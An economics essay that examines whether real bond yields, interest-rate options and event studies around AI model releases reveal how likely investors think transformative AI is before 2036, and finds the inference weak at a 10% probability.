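At a real yield of 2.92%, a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $75 today. Suppose that is the price when nobody expects transformative AI. Investors then come to believe there is a 10% chance that AI will make the $100 worthless to them, because they will be dead or so rich that money no longer matters. The bond still has a 90% chance of being as useful as before, so they will pay 90% of the old price, or $67.50. The yield rises by about 1.1 percentage points, to 4.0%.

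It can't rise further, because a bond cannot be worth less than nothing. If transformative AI has a probability p of arriving before the bond matures in h years, the yield rises by at most

−ln(1 − p) / h

For a 10% chance and a ten-year bond, the formula gives a limit of 1.05 percentage points. (The example gives slightly more because it uses annual rather than continuous compounding.) The limit is the same whether growth jumps to 30% or to 300%.

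This explains why real rates can be strong evidence against near-certainty but weak evidence against a 10% chance. If investors are certain of a boom, faster growth keeps pushing the rate up, because they have no other outcome in which they would want to own the bond. If they give the boom only a 10% chance, the bond's price depends mainly on what it would be worth to them without a boom. The limit also explains why extinction risk made little difference in the simulations. After a decade or more of 30% growth, people are so rich that a bond is worth very little to them, so extinction can't reduce its value much further.

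The formula assumes that life without transformative AI stays the same. If companies borrow heavily to build data centers, real rates can rise by more than the limit even if nobody believes in explosive growth.

### A ten-year bond

A ten-year bond bought in late 2026 matures in late 2036, so it fits the question better than a thirty-year one. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving during that decade, that every date is equally likely, and that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% when it arrives, with no risk of extinction.

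If transformative AI arrives halfway through the bond's term, five years of 30% growth leave people consuming about 3.4 times as much at maturity as they would have without it. With γ = 1, this reduces the value of the bond's payment to 29% of what it would have been. The payment is worth less the earlier transformative AI arrives. Averaged over all arrival dates, it keeps 37% of its value, so the bond loses 63%. A 10% chance of transformative AI therefore lowers the bond's price by 6.3%, which raises its yield by 0.65 percentage points.

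Chow and colleagues estimated a γ close to 0.5 from forecasters' expectations. With γ = 0.5, the average loss is 42% and the yield rises by only 0.43 points. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | Rise with γ = 1 (points) | Rise with γ = 0.5 (points) | Highest possible rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
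| 5% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 |

To tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance, an economist would have to detect a difference in real interest rates of about 0.6 percentage points with γ = 1, or 0.4 points with γ = 0.5. Telling 10% from 5% would require detecting a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

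Even these figures are probably too high, since most people who give transformative AI a 10% chance before 2036 think it would come late in the period. If all the probability falls in the second half of the decade, the rise for a 10% chance is 0.43 points with γ = 1 and 0.26 with γ = 0.5. Extinction risk would push the figures up, because extinction makes the bond worthless whenever it happens. If all of the 10% were extinction risk, the rise would be the full 1.05 points.

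We can also subtract the table's figures from the actual ten-year real yield, which was 2.92% in mid-November 2026, to estimate what the yield would have been without any chance of transformative AI. If γ is 1 and investors gave transformative AI a 10% chance, that yield would have been about 2.3%, which would be unremarkable. At 50% it would have been about −0.8%, and at 90% below −5%. Ten-year real yields did fall below −1% during the pandemic, but the Federal Reserve was then holding short-term rates near zero and buying bonds on a huge scale. It is hard to see why yields would be negative now without the chance of transformative AI, since governments are borrowing heavily and the Fed's own rate is well above 3%.

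The market evidence against a 90% chance is overwhelming. The evidence against a 50% chance is good, though weaker than the simulations for thirty-year bonds suggest. With γ = 0.5, a 50% chance requires an underlying yield of about 0.5%, which was ordinary in the 2010s.

### How much real rates move for other reasons

Large movements in real yields are common. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (FRED, 2026), the average thirty-year TIPS yield fell from 2.1% in February 2011 to 0.8% that November. It rose by 1.1 points between April and December 2013. Between December 2021 and October 2022 it rose by 2.1 points, from −0.4% to 1.7%, which is about twice the largest effect that a 10% chance of transformative AI could have on a ten-year bond's yield.

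Chow and colleagues noticed the last of these movements but thought inflation, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. The dates support them, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the average yield was lower in December than in October. But if economists can attribute a two-point move to other causes, they can hardly treat the presence or absence of a half-point move as evidence about AI.

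Recent ten-year bond yields show the same problem on a smaller scale. The average ten-year TIPS yield rose from 2.18% in June 2026 to 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). That rise of 0.6 points in four months is about the same as the difference in yield between a 1% and a 10% chance of transformative AI. In November, the yield rose by almost half that amount in ten days.

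Some of this movement comes from the term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Economists have to subtract it to work out what investors expect, but nobody can observe it. The New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board each publish estimates for ordinary ten-year bonds, based on different models, and these have often differed by half a percentage point or more. TIPS are also harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, which can raise their yields. In the autumn of 2008 TIPS yields jumped when investors needed cash, although hardly anyone expected a boom.

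The model also overestimated the thirty-year real rate, predicting 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues call this a known weakness of such a simple model and note that adding other motives for saving would lower the predicted rate. They therefore rely on the predicted *change* in the rate instead of its level. This is reasonable when the predicted change is 6.5 points, but when it is 0.65 points, the error of 1.2 points is almost twice as large. Measuring a change also requires knowing what rates would have been without AI.

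More data would not solve this, because the real rate in a world where nobody expects transformative AI shifts with government borrowing, central bank policy and people's need to save for retirement. Economists can't estimate it more precisely by waiting, as they can with average productivity growth, where a few more years of figures help because good and bad years partly cancel out. Other countries offer no comparison either, since transformative AI would affect all of them.

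Comparing bonds of different maturities helps a little. If investors thought transformative AI might arrive between 2031 and 2036, ten-year yields should rise and five-year yields should not. With γ = 1 and a 10% chance, the gap between them would widen by 0.43 points. On 4 August 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). That is compatible with a 10% chance, because the gap also depends on the term premium and on where investors expect the Fed to set short-term rates, and it could easily have been slightly negative without AI.

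### Real rates are no longer low

The original argument started from the observation that long-term real rates were low, as they were in 2021 and 2022. The Federal Reserve reported TIPS yields on 4 August 2026 of 2.40% for ten years, 2.75% for twenty years and 2.96% for thirty years. The ten-year yield had risen another half a point by mid-November. In late September, Baker (2026), in *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High, and It's Not Inflation*, noted that the ordinary thirty-year yield had reached 5.4%, the highest since July 2003, and that inflation-protected yields had risen almost in step. That implies a thirty-year real yield of about 3.2%, twice as high as when Chow and colleagues published their argument.

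The model now gives contradictory answers depending on how it is used. Taken literally, it predicts a ten-year real yield of 2.8% in a world without AI, so the actual yield of 2.92% allows only about a 2% chance of transformative AI within ten years. The paper recommends looking at changes in yields instead. The ten-year yield has risen by 1.3 percentage points since the end of 2022, and attributing all of that rise to AI gives a chance of about 19%. With γ = 0.5, the predicted yield without AI falls to 1.9%, and the first method gives a chance of about 22%.

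These figures come from one bond yield and one simple model, yet they fall on both sides of 10%. None of them is a serious estimate of what investors believe.

Chow and colleagues also used a cruder method, which they said took their data "far too seriously". They fitted a straight line to past real rates and the growth that followed. The line predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.6% a year over the next decade, based on a ten-year real rate of 1.6%, and that the British economy would grow by 0.7%, based on a rate of −0.2%. Extending the line to a real rate of 2.92% gives growth of about 4% a year. Few economists would forecast that, and yields have more likely risen for reasons unrelated to growth.

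Economists mostly agree that expected inflation does not explain the rise in yields. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year yields since late February came mainly from real yields. Between 4 August and mid-November, the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.49 percentage points and the TIPS yield by 0.52, so the part that reflects expected inflation did not increase.

Accounts differ on how much AI has contributed to the rise in real yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that real yields had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验*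 (2026). The American government was on course for a deficit of about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP.

Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes the rise in yields to technology companies' borrowing. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, more cautiously calls AI investment one of the forces behind high interest rates.

The economist Robin Brooks thinks the deficit is the main cause of high yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026), he compares how much each part of the American economy saves and invests, and finds that government borrowing is large by historical standards while corporate borrowing is far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s. AI shares fell sharply in early November because investors feared tighter rules on data centers, which gave him a way to test his view. If AI investment had been holding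 yields up, they should have fallen too, but he reports in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) that they barely moved.

That is a sensible test, but one week of yields is weak evidence. The ten-year real yield was 2.63% at the end of that week, somewhat below its October average, but rose to 2.91% a week later. Something other than AI could have pushed yields up just as the sell-off was pushing them down. His comparison of saving and investment seems stronger, because it covers a longer period and does not depend on the timing of one event.

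Baker doubts that deficits raise interest rates directly, but thinks they could if investors expect the Fed to respond by raising rates. He also mentions the cost of the war with Iran, borrowing for data centers and unpredictable American policy. 金融界 quotes a bond portfolio manager at Mirabaud Asset Management who thinks that in Europe, spending on defense, energy security and infrastructure matters more than spending on AI.

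Even if AI companies' borrowing explains most of the rise, that would not show that anyone expects transformative AI. A company that borrows at 6% to build a data center has to expect a return above 6%, but it could earn that by selling AI services to ordinary businesses in an economy that grows by 3% a year. Yields could therefore rise a lot even if investors expect AI to be only a very good business.

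Real rates are thus no longer low. They are still much lower than they would be if investors thought transformative AI was nearly certain to arrive within ten years, which was also the strong part of the argument in 2023. The weaker inference, that the probability is below 10%, relied on rates being low, which is no longer true.

### Could option prices do better?

A bond yield combines every possible future into one number, so a small chance of an extreme outcome is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the likely outcomes. Options on interest rates, which pay only if a rate passes an agreed level, could separate the two. By comparing the prices of options with different levels, economists can estimate how much weight investors give to each range of outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier work that recovers probabilities from option prices, but their own study uses bonds.

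If only a growth explosion could push short-term interest rates above 10%, a contract that pays $1 in ten years if rates are then above that level would be a bet on transformative AI. Under the assumptions of the ten-year example with γ = 1, the contract would cost about 4% as much as a bond that pays $1 on the same date if the chance of transformative AI were 10%, and about 0.4% as much if the chance were 1%. These percentages are lower than the probabilities because the contract pays when people are already rich. The tenfold difference in price should be far easier to notice than the 0.6-point difference in yield.

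This method cannot detect a risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi show that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures in which money still has some value to investors. A risk of extinction lowers the prices of the option and the bond by the same percentage, so their ratio doesn't change. The chance of a future so abundant that nobody cares about an extra dollar has the same effect.

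An option that expires earlier could avoid this problem if investors had some warning. Suppose that by 2031 they become convinced that transformative AI is two years away. Interest rates would jump at once, while people were still alive and not yet much richer, and an option expiring in 2031 would pay its owner in full. If transformative AI arrived without warning, the option would already have expired worthless.

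High inflation could also trigger the payment, because most traded interest-rate options depend on ordinary rates, not real ones. American short-term rates went well above 10% in the early 1980s, when the Fed was fighting inflation. Suppose something similar had a 3% chance of happening without transformative AI. The imaginary contract would then cost about 7% as much as the bond if the chance of transformative AI were 10%, and a little over 3% as much if it were 1%. An economist would need a good estimate of the risk of extreme inflation before drawing any conclusion about AI.

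Actual options markets are also thin at such extreme levels. Dealers mostly trade contracts that pay when rates move by a few percentage points, and they charge extra for taking on a small risk of an enormous loss. Inflation risk and dealers' charges both push up the price of extreme options, so a high price would be ambiguous. A very low price would be more informative, because it would suggest that investors see little chance of a growth explosion that people survive and that markets notice before the option expires.

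## Could the prospect of transformative AI lower interest rates instead?

Betting on transformative AI with bonds or interest-rate options makes sense only if rates rise when investors come to expect it. Several economists have described ways that this expectation might lower rates instead, and these gained attention after Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of major AI models. Most of these accounts keep the Ramsey rule's central idea that people save less if an extra dollar will matter less to them later. They differ from the standard model on who buys the bonds and how much a future dollar will matter to those buyers.

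### Saving to own a share of AI

When AI takes over a job, the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks how people would prepare for that. In his model, AI replaces all human labor on the day it arrives, and productivity then grows by 30% a year. Each household receives a share of the AI labor that depends on how much capital it owns that day. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

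Households therefore compete to own capital. At first they save around 80% of economic output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They all start equal and save equally, so nobody gets ahead, and everyone would be better off if they agreed to save less.

So much saving lowers the return on machines and buildings, but it need not lower interest rates. Bonds do not count towards a household's share of AI labor, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate also makes up for the stake in AI that the lender gives up. The table shows the resulting rates for two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one based on Ajeya Cotra's views and the other on the forecasting site Metaculus.

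| Forecast | 1-year rate, no competition | 1-year rate, competition | 30-year rate, no competition | 30-year rate, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

The one-year rate triples or more with competition but hardly moves without it, because transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. If this model were right, real rates in 2026 would be much stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI than they are in the standard model.

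The result depends on assuming that bonds, unlike capital, earn their holders no share of AI labor. Maresca allows that politics as well as markets could decide who controls AI, and political influence can come from any kind of wealth, including bonds. If bonds earned a share as capital does, the one-year interest rate would match the return on capital. Competition for AI labor would then lower interest rates, because the saving it prompts drives down that return.

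The model also holds the total amount of AI labor fixed. One commenter in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that savings pay for data centers and so help create more AI. If so, saving would be less of a wasteful contest than the model implies.

### Workers who can only buy safe assets

A year later, Maresca published a model with the opposite result. According to the abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, widens from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast.

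The difference comes from inequality. According to the paper, as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on their wages and have no access to risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They put their savings into safe assets, which lowers the safe rate.

Suppose a worker expects to consume as much in ten years as today. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, they will lend for ten years at a real rate of 1%. Then suppose AI creates an even chance that they will have only half as much to live on in ten years. If that happens, a dollar will be worth twice as much to them as it is today, so the expected value of a dollar in ten years is 1.5 times that of a dollar today. They will therefore lend at a real rate as low as −3%. This calculation is the same whether the whole economy grows by 11% or 30% a year, as long as the growth goes to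 other people.

Greater income inequality can lower interest rates even without AI. *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (Light, 2019) shows that it does so when incomes fluctuate and people can save only in a safe bond. The bond manager PIMCO applies similar reasoning to the present. It argues that new technology raised most people's incomes in the late 1990s, whereas current share prices suggest that the gains from AI will go to a smaller group and leave many workers worried about their jobs.

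For the safe rate to stay near zero, though, something has to stop the owners of AI from borrowing. Otherwise, they could borrow at almost no cost, buy shares that return over 20 percentage points more, and spend some of their future wealth early, which would push the rate back up. They might not borrow enough to do this because the shares are very risky, or because nobody will lend them enough. But today's large technology companies borrow tens of billions of dollars without much difficulty.

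The workers in this story also differ from the foreign governments, pension funds, banks and investment funds that hold most long-term Treasuries. Workers' savings reach the bond market indirectly, through bank deposits and pensions, but many pension funds also own shares and would gain from an AI boom.

### Wealthy people who save most of what they gain

Rates could also fall because the winners save so much. Rich households save a larger fraction of their income than poor ones, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, total saving rises. In Caballero's model, the owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

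r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they like having it. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from one third to one, the rate falls from 3% to 2%. Workers do not have to become poorer for this to happen. Their share of income falls, but their wages rise, because firms also invest in the ordinary equipment that people use.

Andrews and Farboodi present this as a possible reason for good news about AI to lower yields, but in the June 2026 version of their paper, rates rise first. Investors become too optimistic and bid up the price of capital, firms invest heavily, and the demand for funds raises the interest rate. The rate ends up lower only if firms have installed enough capital by the time prices correct. If the correction comes too early, the economy returns to where it began. A thirty-year bond bought at the start could cover the periods of both higher and lower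 rates, so even the direction of its yield depends on how long the boom lasts.

The low rate in this model also belongs to an economy that has stopped growing. While the owners' consumption (c) is still growing, the rate is

r = ρ − θc + growth of c

This is the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 and an extra term for the love of wealth. In the settled economy, that term can lower the rate by at most ρ, which is four percentage points in the example, while consumption growth of 30% raises it by 30 points. The love of wealth would have to be far stronger to keep rates low during explosive growth. Caballero chose his numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data.

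Firms could also hold rates down by delaying investment. If a company cannot undo an investment and expects to know much more next year, good but uncertain news may lead it to postpone building. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Raj Chetty in which interest rates fall for this reason. AI companies were still investing heavily in 2026, however. An investor quoted in Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* put their capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and expected close to $1 trillion in 2027.

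### Safer government bonds

A Treasury yield includes some compensation for the risk that the government will default or let inflation erode its debt. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that good news about AI reduces that risk. Faster economic growth raises tax revenue, but spending on programs such as Medicare depends mostly on the number of older people. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower than expected for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

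Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of the government's $32 trillion of debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully accounted for this, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. The article gives a figure of 1.01 points elsewhere, so the estimate is rough.

Even in this calculation, faster growth raises the underlying real rate, roughly one for one in the long run. Without that increase, the gain would be $2.5 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. Yields fall only because their other components fall by more. Lower expected inflation accounts for 0.39 of the 1.01 points and would not affect the yield on TIPS. The remaining 0.6 points or so, mostly from a lower term premium, would almost exactly cancel the 0.65 points that a 10% chance of transformative AI adds to the ten-year real yield with γ =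 1.

A lower risk of default could not cancel a much larger rise in interest rates. A bond never pays more than it promises, so once investors are sure of repayment, faster growth cannot make it any safer. The Ramsey effect has no such limit if investors are certain of the boom, so faster expected growth would keep pushing rates up.

The government might also spend the money or cut taxes. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, after the surpluses of the late 1990s. Much federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, so an AI boom that replaced workers could bring in less than the historical relationship suggests, just as more people needed help. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, reports the Yale Budget Lab's warning that AI would fix the debt only if Washington abandoned displaced workers. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability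 in the US*, a Brookings working paper, also considers longer lives, more defense spending and higher interest rates.

If AI made an American default less likely, insurance against one should become cheaper when AI improves. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year default insurance around model releases. This counts against the idea that AI progress makes investors worry less about default, but they might still worry less about inflation, which the insurance does not cover.

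### What a future dollar will buy

If people can only buy more of the same things, an extra dollar is plausibly worth less to them as they get richer. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. A family with forty horses has little use for another, so they might see no point in saving. They would see a reason to save if they expected somebody to invent antibiotics.

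AI might likewise create products that keep extra money valuable. But with growth of 30% a year, people would be consuming almost fourteen times as much after ten years as they do today, compared with 1.2 times as much if growth stayed at 2%. With γ = 1, the new products would have to make a dollar about eleven times as valuable as it would be without them just to leave the ten-year real rate unchanged.

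Longer life is perhaps the most plausible way transformative AI could lower interest rates. In *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought that AI could make extra consumption more valuable by extending people's lives. Another replied that this depends on what the extra years cost and how much people care about the distant future. One commenter also argued that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but have not reversed it. On that view, low rates are still some evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

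Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, from January 2025, quotes a related argument by Nicholas Decker, who observes that growth can mean more goods or better ones. If televisions and everything else improved greatly but cost the same, a dollar would buy more enjoyment in the future, so people would want to save more.

This is true only for some values of γ. Suppose everything becomes twice as good at the same price, people value this as much as having twice as much of everything, and they spend as many dollars as before. An extra dollar then becomes 41% more valuable if γ is 0.5, keeps the same value if γ is 1, and loses half its value if γ is 2.

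Decker's argument applies to real yields mainly when the official price index misses improvements in product quality. Statisticians try to count a better product at an unchanged price as a price cut. If they succeeded completely, they would report falling prices, and a bond linked to the index would pay fewer dollars. Its holder would get no benefit from the improvement, and the real rate would rise as the Ramsey rule predicts.

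Entirely new products are harder to measure than better televisions. Real consumption growth weights each good by its share of spending, and Trammell explains that this measure works well only under narrow conditions, including that everyone has the same preferences. A product that does not yet exist has no share of spending, so its invention adds nothing to measured growth, however much people want it. AI could therefore transform people's lives while measured growth stayed well below 30%, and real rates would not have to rise to 31%.

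### Keeping up with other people

People may also judge their consumption by comparing it with other people's, which is one of the exceptions that Chow and colleagues allow. Suppose everyone consumes $50,000 a year now and will consume $500,000 a year in ten years. Consuming an extra $1,000 would put someone $1,000 ahead of their neighbors in either year. If they care about that gap in dollars, the boom gives them no reason to save less, and the real rate stays at ρ, or 1%.

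But $1,000 puts a person 2% ahead of neighbors who consume $50,000 and only 0.2% ahead of neighbors who consume $500,000. If people care about the percentage, an extra dollar loses nine tenths of its value over the decade, as in the standard model with γ = 1, so the real rate rises just as much. The percentage seems the more natural comparison, since a slightly better car would impress the neighbors less if everyone were much richer. If so, envy is a weak reason to doubt the standard prediction.

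### Extinction still raises rates

None of these mechanisms would make a bond worth anything after human extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years still adds about 1.05 percentage points to the ten-year real yield, regardless of inequality, envy or new products in the futures where humanity survives.

Other effects can still hide the rise in interest rates caused by extinction risk. The worker who faces an even chance of losing half their consumption would lend for ten years at −3%. With an added 10% chance of extinction, they would require about −2%, which is still so low that an economist would be unlikely to infer a fear of extinction from it. Inequality can therefore hide the effect of a moderate extinction risk. Safer government finances can too, since they might lower real yields by about half a percentage point. Caballero's wealthy savers could hide it only after the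 boom, because during the boom they also push rates up.

Maresca's 2025 model leaves out the risk of extinction. Including it would make lenders demand higher interest rates, but it would also weaken people's incentive to compete for AI labor, because they would gain nothing from their share if they died. The one-year rate could end up above or below the model's 10% to 16%.

New products and envy, by contrast, can remove the effect of growth on real rates without offsetting the effect of extinction. If either were strong enough, investors who expected abundance would leave rates unchanged, while those who expected extinction would raise them. Low rates would then be evidence about whether investors feared extinction, but not about whether they expected abundance.

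### Can growth of 30% leave most people behind?

Inequality is the most plausible of these reasons for rates to fall, but it becomes less plausible as growth gets faster. If workers start with 60% of income, their share must fall to about 4% for a decade of 30% annual growth to leave them no better off. Even if AI took every job, a government could roughly double former workers' original incomes by giving them a tenth of the extra output. At the 11% annual growth in Maresca's 2026 model, output nearly triples in a decade, so workers' share would have to fall only to 21%, though that is still a large drop.

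Gains could also spread through competition between AI companies, which would lower prices, and through pensions, since many workers own some shares that way. People who expected this would have less reason to buy bonds out of fear.

However, savers would have to be confident of getting their share of the gains. A worker who thinks it 90% likely that AI will make everyone rich, and 10% likely that it will leave them with a tenth of their present consumption, still wants a safe bond for the bad case. With γ = 1, a dollar in the bad case would be worth ten times as much to them as a dollar today. Even if a dollar were worthless to them in the good case, a future dollar would on average be worth at least as much as one today, so they would lend at a real rate of 1% or less. The early years of a boom might also bring layoffs before any redistribution. The claim that gains must spread is therefore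 convincing about the average outcome, but less so about how frightened savers would behave.

A low real rate can thus mean that investors expect ordinary growth, or that bond buyers expect a boom and fear missing out on it. Suppose an economist thinks there is a one in three chance that expecting transformative AI would leave rates flat or lower. Low rates would then be at least a third as likely if investors expect transformative AI as if they don't. The likelihood ratio against such expectations is therefore at most three to one, even if they could never produce low rates in the standard model.

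One in three is probably too high for investors nearly certain of 30% growth, because so many people would have to miss out on such large gains, but it is not obviously too high for investors who give transformative AI a 10% chance. In the standard model, that belief raises the ten-year real yield so little that a modest increase in precautionary saving or in confidence about the government's finances could offset the rise.

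## How do bond yields move when new AI models are released?

Many things affect the level of real interest rates, so economists can't easily isolate the effect of AI. An event study avoids part of this problem by looking only at how prices change around a particular kind of news. Andrews and Farboodi did this for releases of major AI models. If investors learn something about AI from a release, and other important news is no more likely to arrive in those weeks than in others, the average change in yields across many releases should reflect what they learned.

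The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates for models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Treasury yields fell around these dates, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

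In the standard model, yields should rise when investors become more confident of an AI boom. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and called the decline "very, very surprising".

### Could the falls be chance?

Treasury yields often move by ten basis points for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields changed around each set. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect. This permutation test assumes that a laboratory could just as easily have released its model on any other trading day of the same year.

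Laboratories may instead time their releases in response to one another, so Andrews and Farboodi also ran a time-shift test. The test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs many months of data after each release, so it covers only the 22 dates up to early July 2025 and is less likely to detect a real effect.

Both tests compare yields 15 or 30 trading days before a release with yields the same number of days after it. Andrews and Farboodi looked at a dozen combinations of bond type and maturity, so one could easily look unusual by chance. The p-values in the table include their correction for this.

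| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all 30 releases is significant at the usual 0.05 level in one of four tests. Using two windows also gives two chances to find a significant result, and correcting for that doubles the best p-value to 0.078. This is fairly weak evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general.

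### Good and bad news about AI progress

The evidence is stronger for releases that made AI progress look faster. To identify them, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from the website Metaculus of when somebody will announce the first general AI system. This has to be a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news about AI progress if the median forecast moved earlier in the weeks around it, and as bad news if the forecast moved later.

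Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases. Over 15 days, they also tended to fall more around releases that brought the forecast date forward more. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation between the fall in yields and the change in forecast was 0.61 (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). Over 30 days it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose an average of 0.5 percentage points around the supposedly bad releases and 1.3 points around the good ones. This explanation is plausible, but little data supports it. The 2040 forecast had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023, so later releases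 could hardly move it, and it did not change around nine of the 13 supposedly bad releases.

The choice of forecast also matters. Andrews and Farboodi found in the September 2025 version of their paper that forecasts for "weakly general" AI moved earlier around releases, while forecasts for the more demanding system showed no clear shift. They now use the forecasts for the more demanding system to sort the releases.

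### What each release would mean for growth

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, close to the Ramsey rule, to translate the falls into beliefs. In that model, the real interest rate changes by

γ × change in expected growth + change in the annual probability of an extreme outcome

where an extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar no longer matters. They apply this to forward rates, the interest rates for later years that today's bond prices imply. Real forward rates for the period from ten to twenty years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release.

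With γ = 2, investors would have either lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points, lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or done some of both. Greater uncertainty about growth does not fit the data well, because in this model it would lower rates by more for later years, and Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

Each of these changes is small, but over 30 releases they would add up to a fall in expected growth of 1.47 percentage points. Investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would have expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025, which is close to stagnation. With γ = 0.5, which is nearer to Chow and colleagues' estimate, expected growth would have fallen by almost six points, and investors would have expected consumption to shrink by about 4% a year.

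The other interpretation is no easier to believe. If investors' annual probability of an extreme outcome fell by a total of 2.93 percentage points, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which is at least a 26% chance per decade. Investors would then have given up most or all of that belief during three years in which AI improved greatly.

Repeated falls in yields are also odd, because investors who notice the pattern should buy bonds before the next release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a twenty-year zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end, by about 2%. That is a good return for a few weeks, and if traders pursued it, yields would fall well before the release and the pattern would fade. Sorting releases by how forecasts changed partly avoids this objection, since nobody knows in advance which way the forecast will move.

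Long-term real yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so something else more than offset any fall around releases. AI news on other days may have contributed. In October 2026, strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

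Even if the estimates are right, they mostly concern the period after 2035. For a model released in December 2025, "ten to twenty years ahead" means the end of 2035 to the end of 2045. Investors could have changed their expectations for that decade without changing their expectations for the years before 2036.

### From "No" to "may take seriously"

Andrews and Farboodi first released their study in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. They wrote that investors seemed to take AI's effects on growth seriously, but that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about the direction of those effects. In September they changed the title to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The blog Marginal Revolution posted the word "No" followed by the paper's abstract, with no other commentary.

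In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) told a general audience that investors seemed "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth". By July 2026, their abstract instead concluded that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI".

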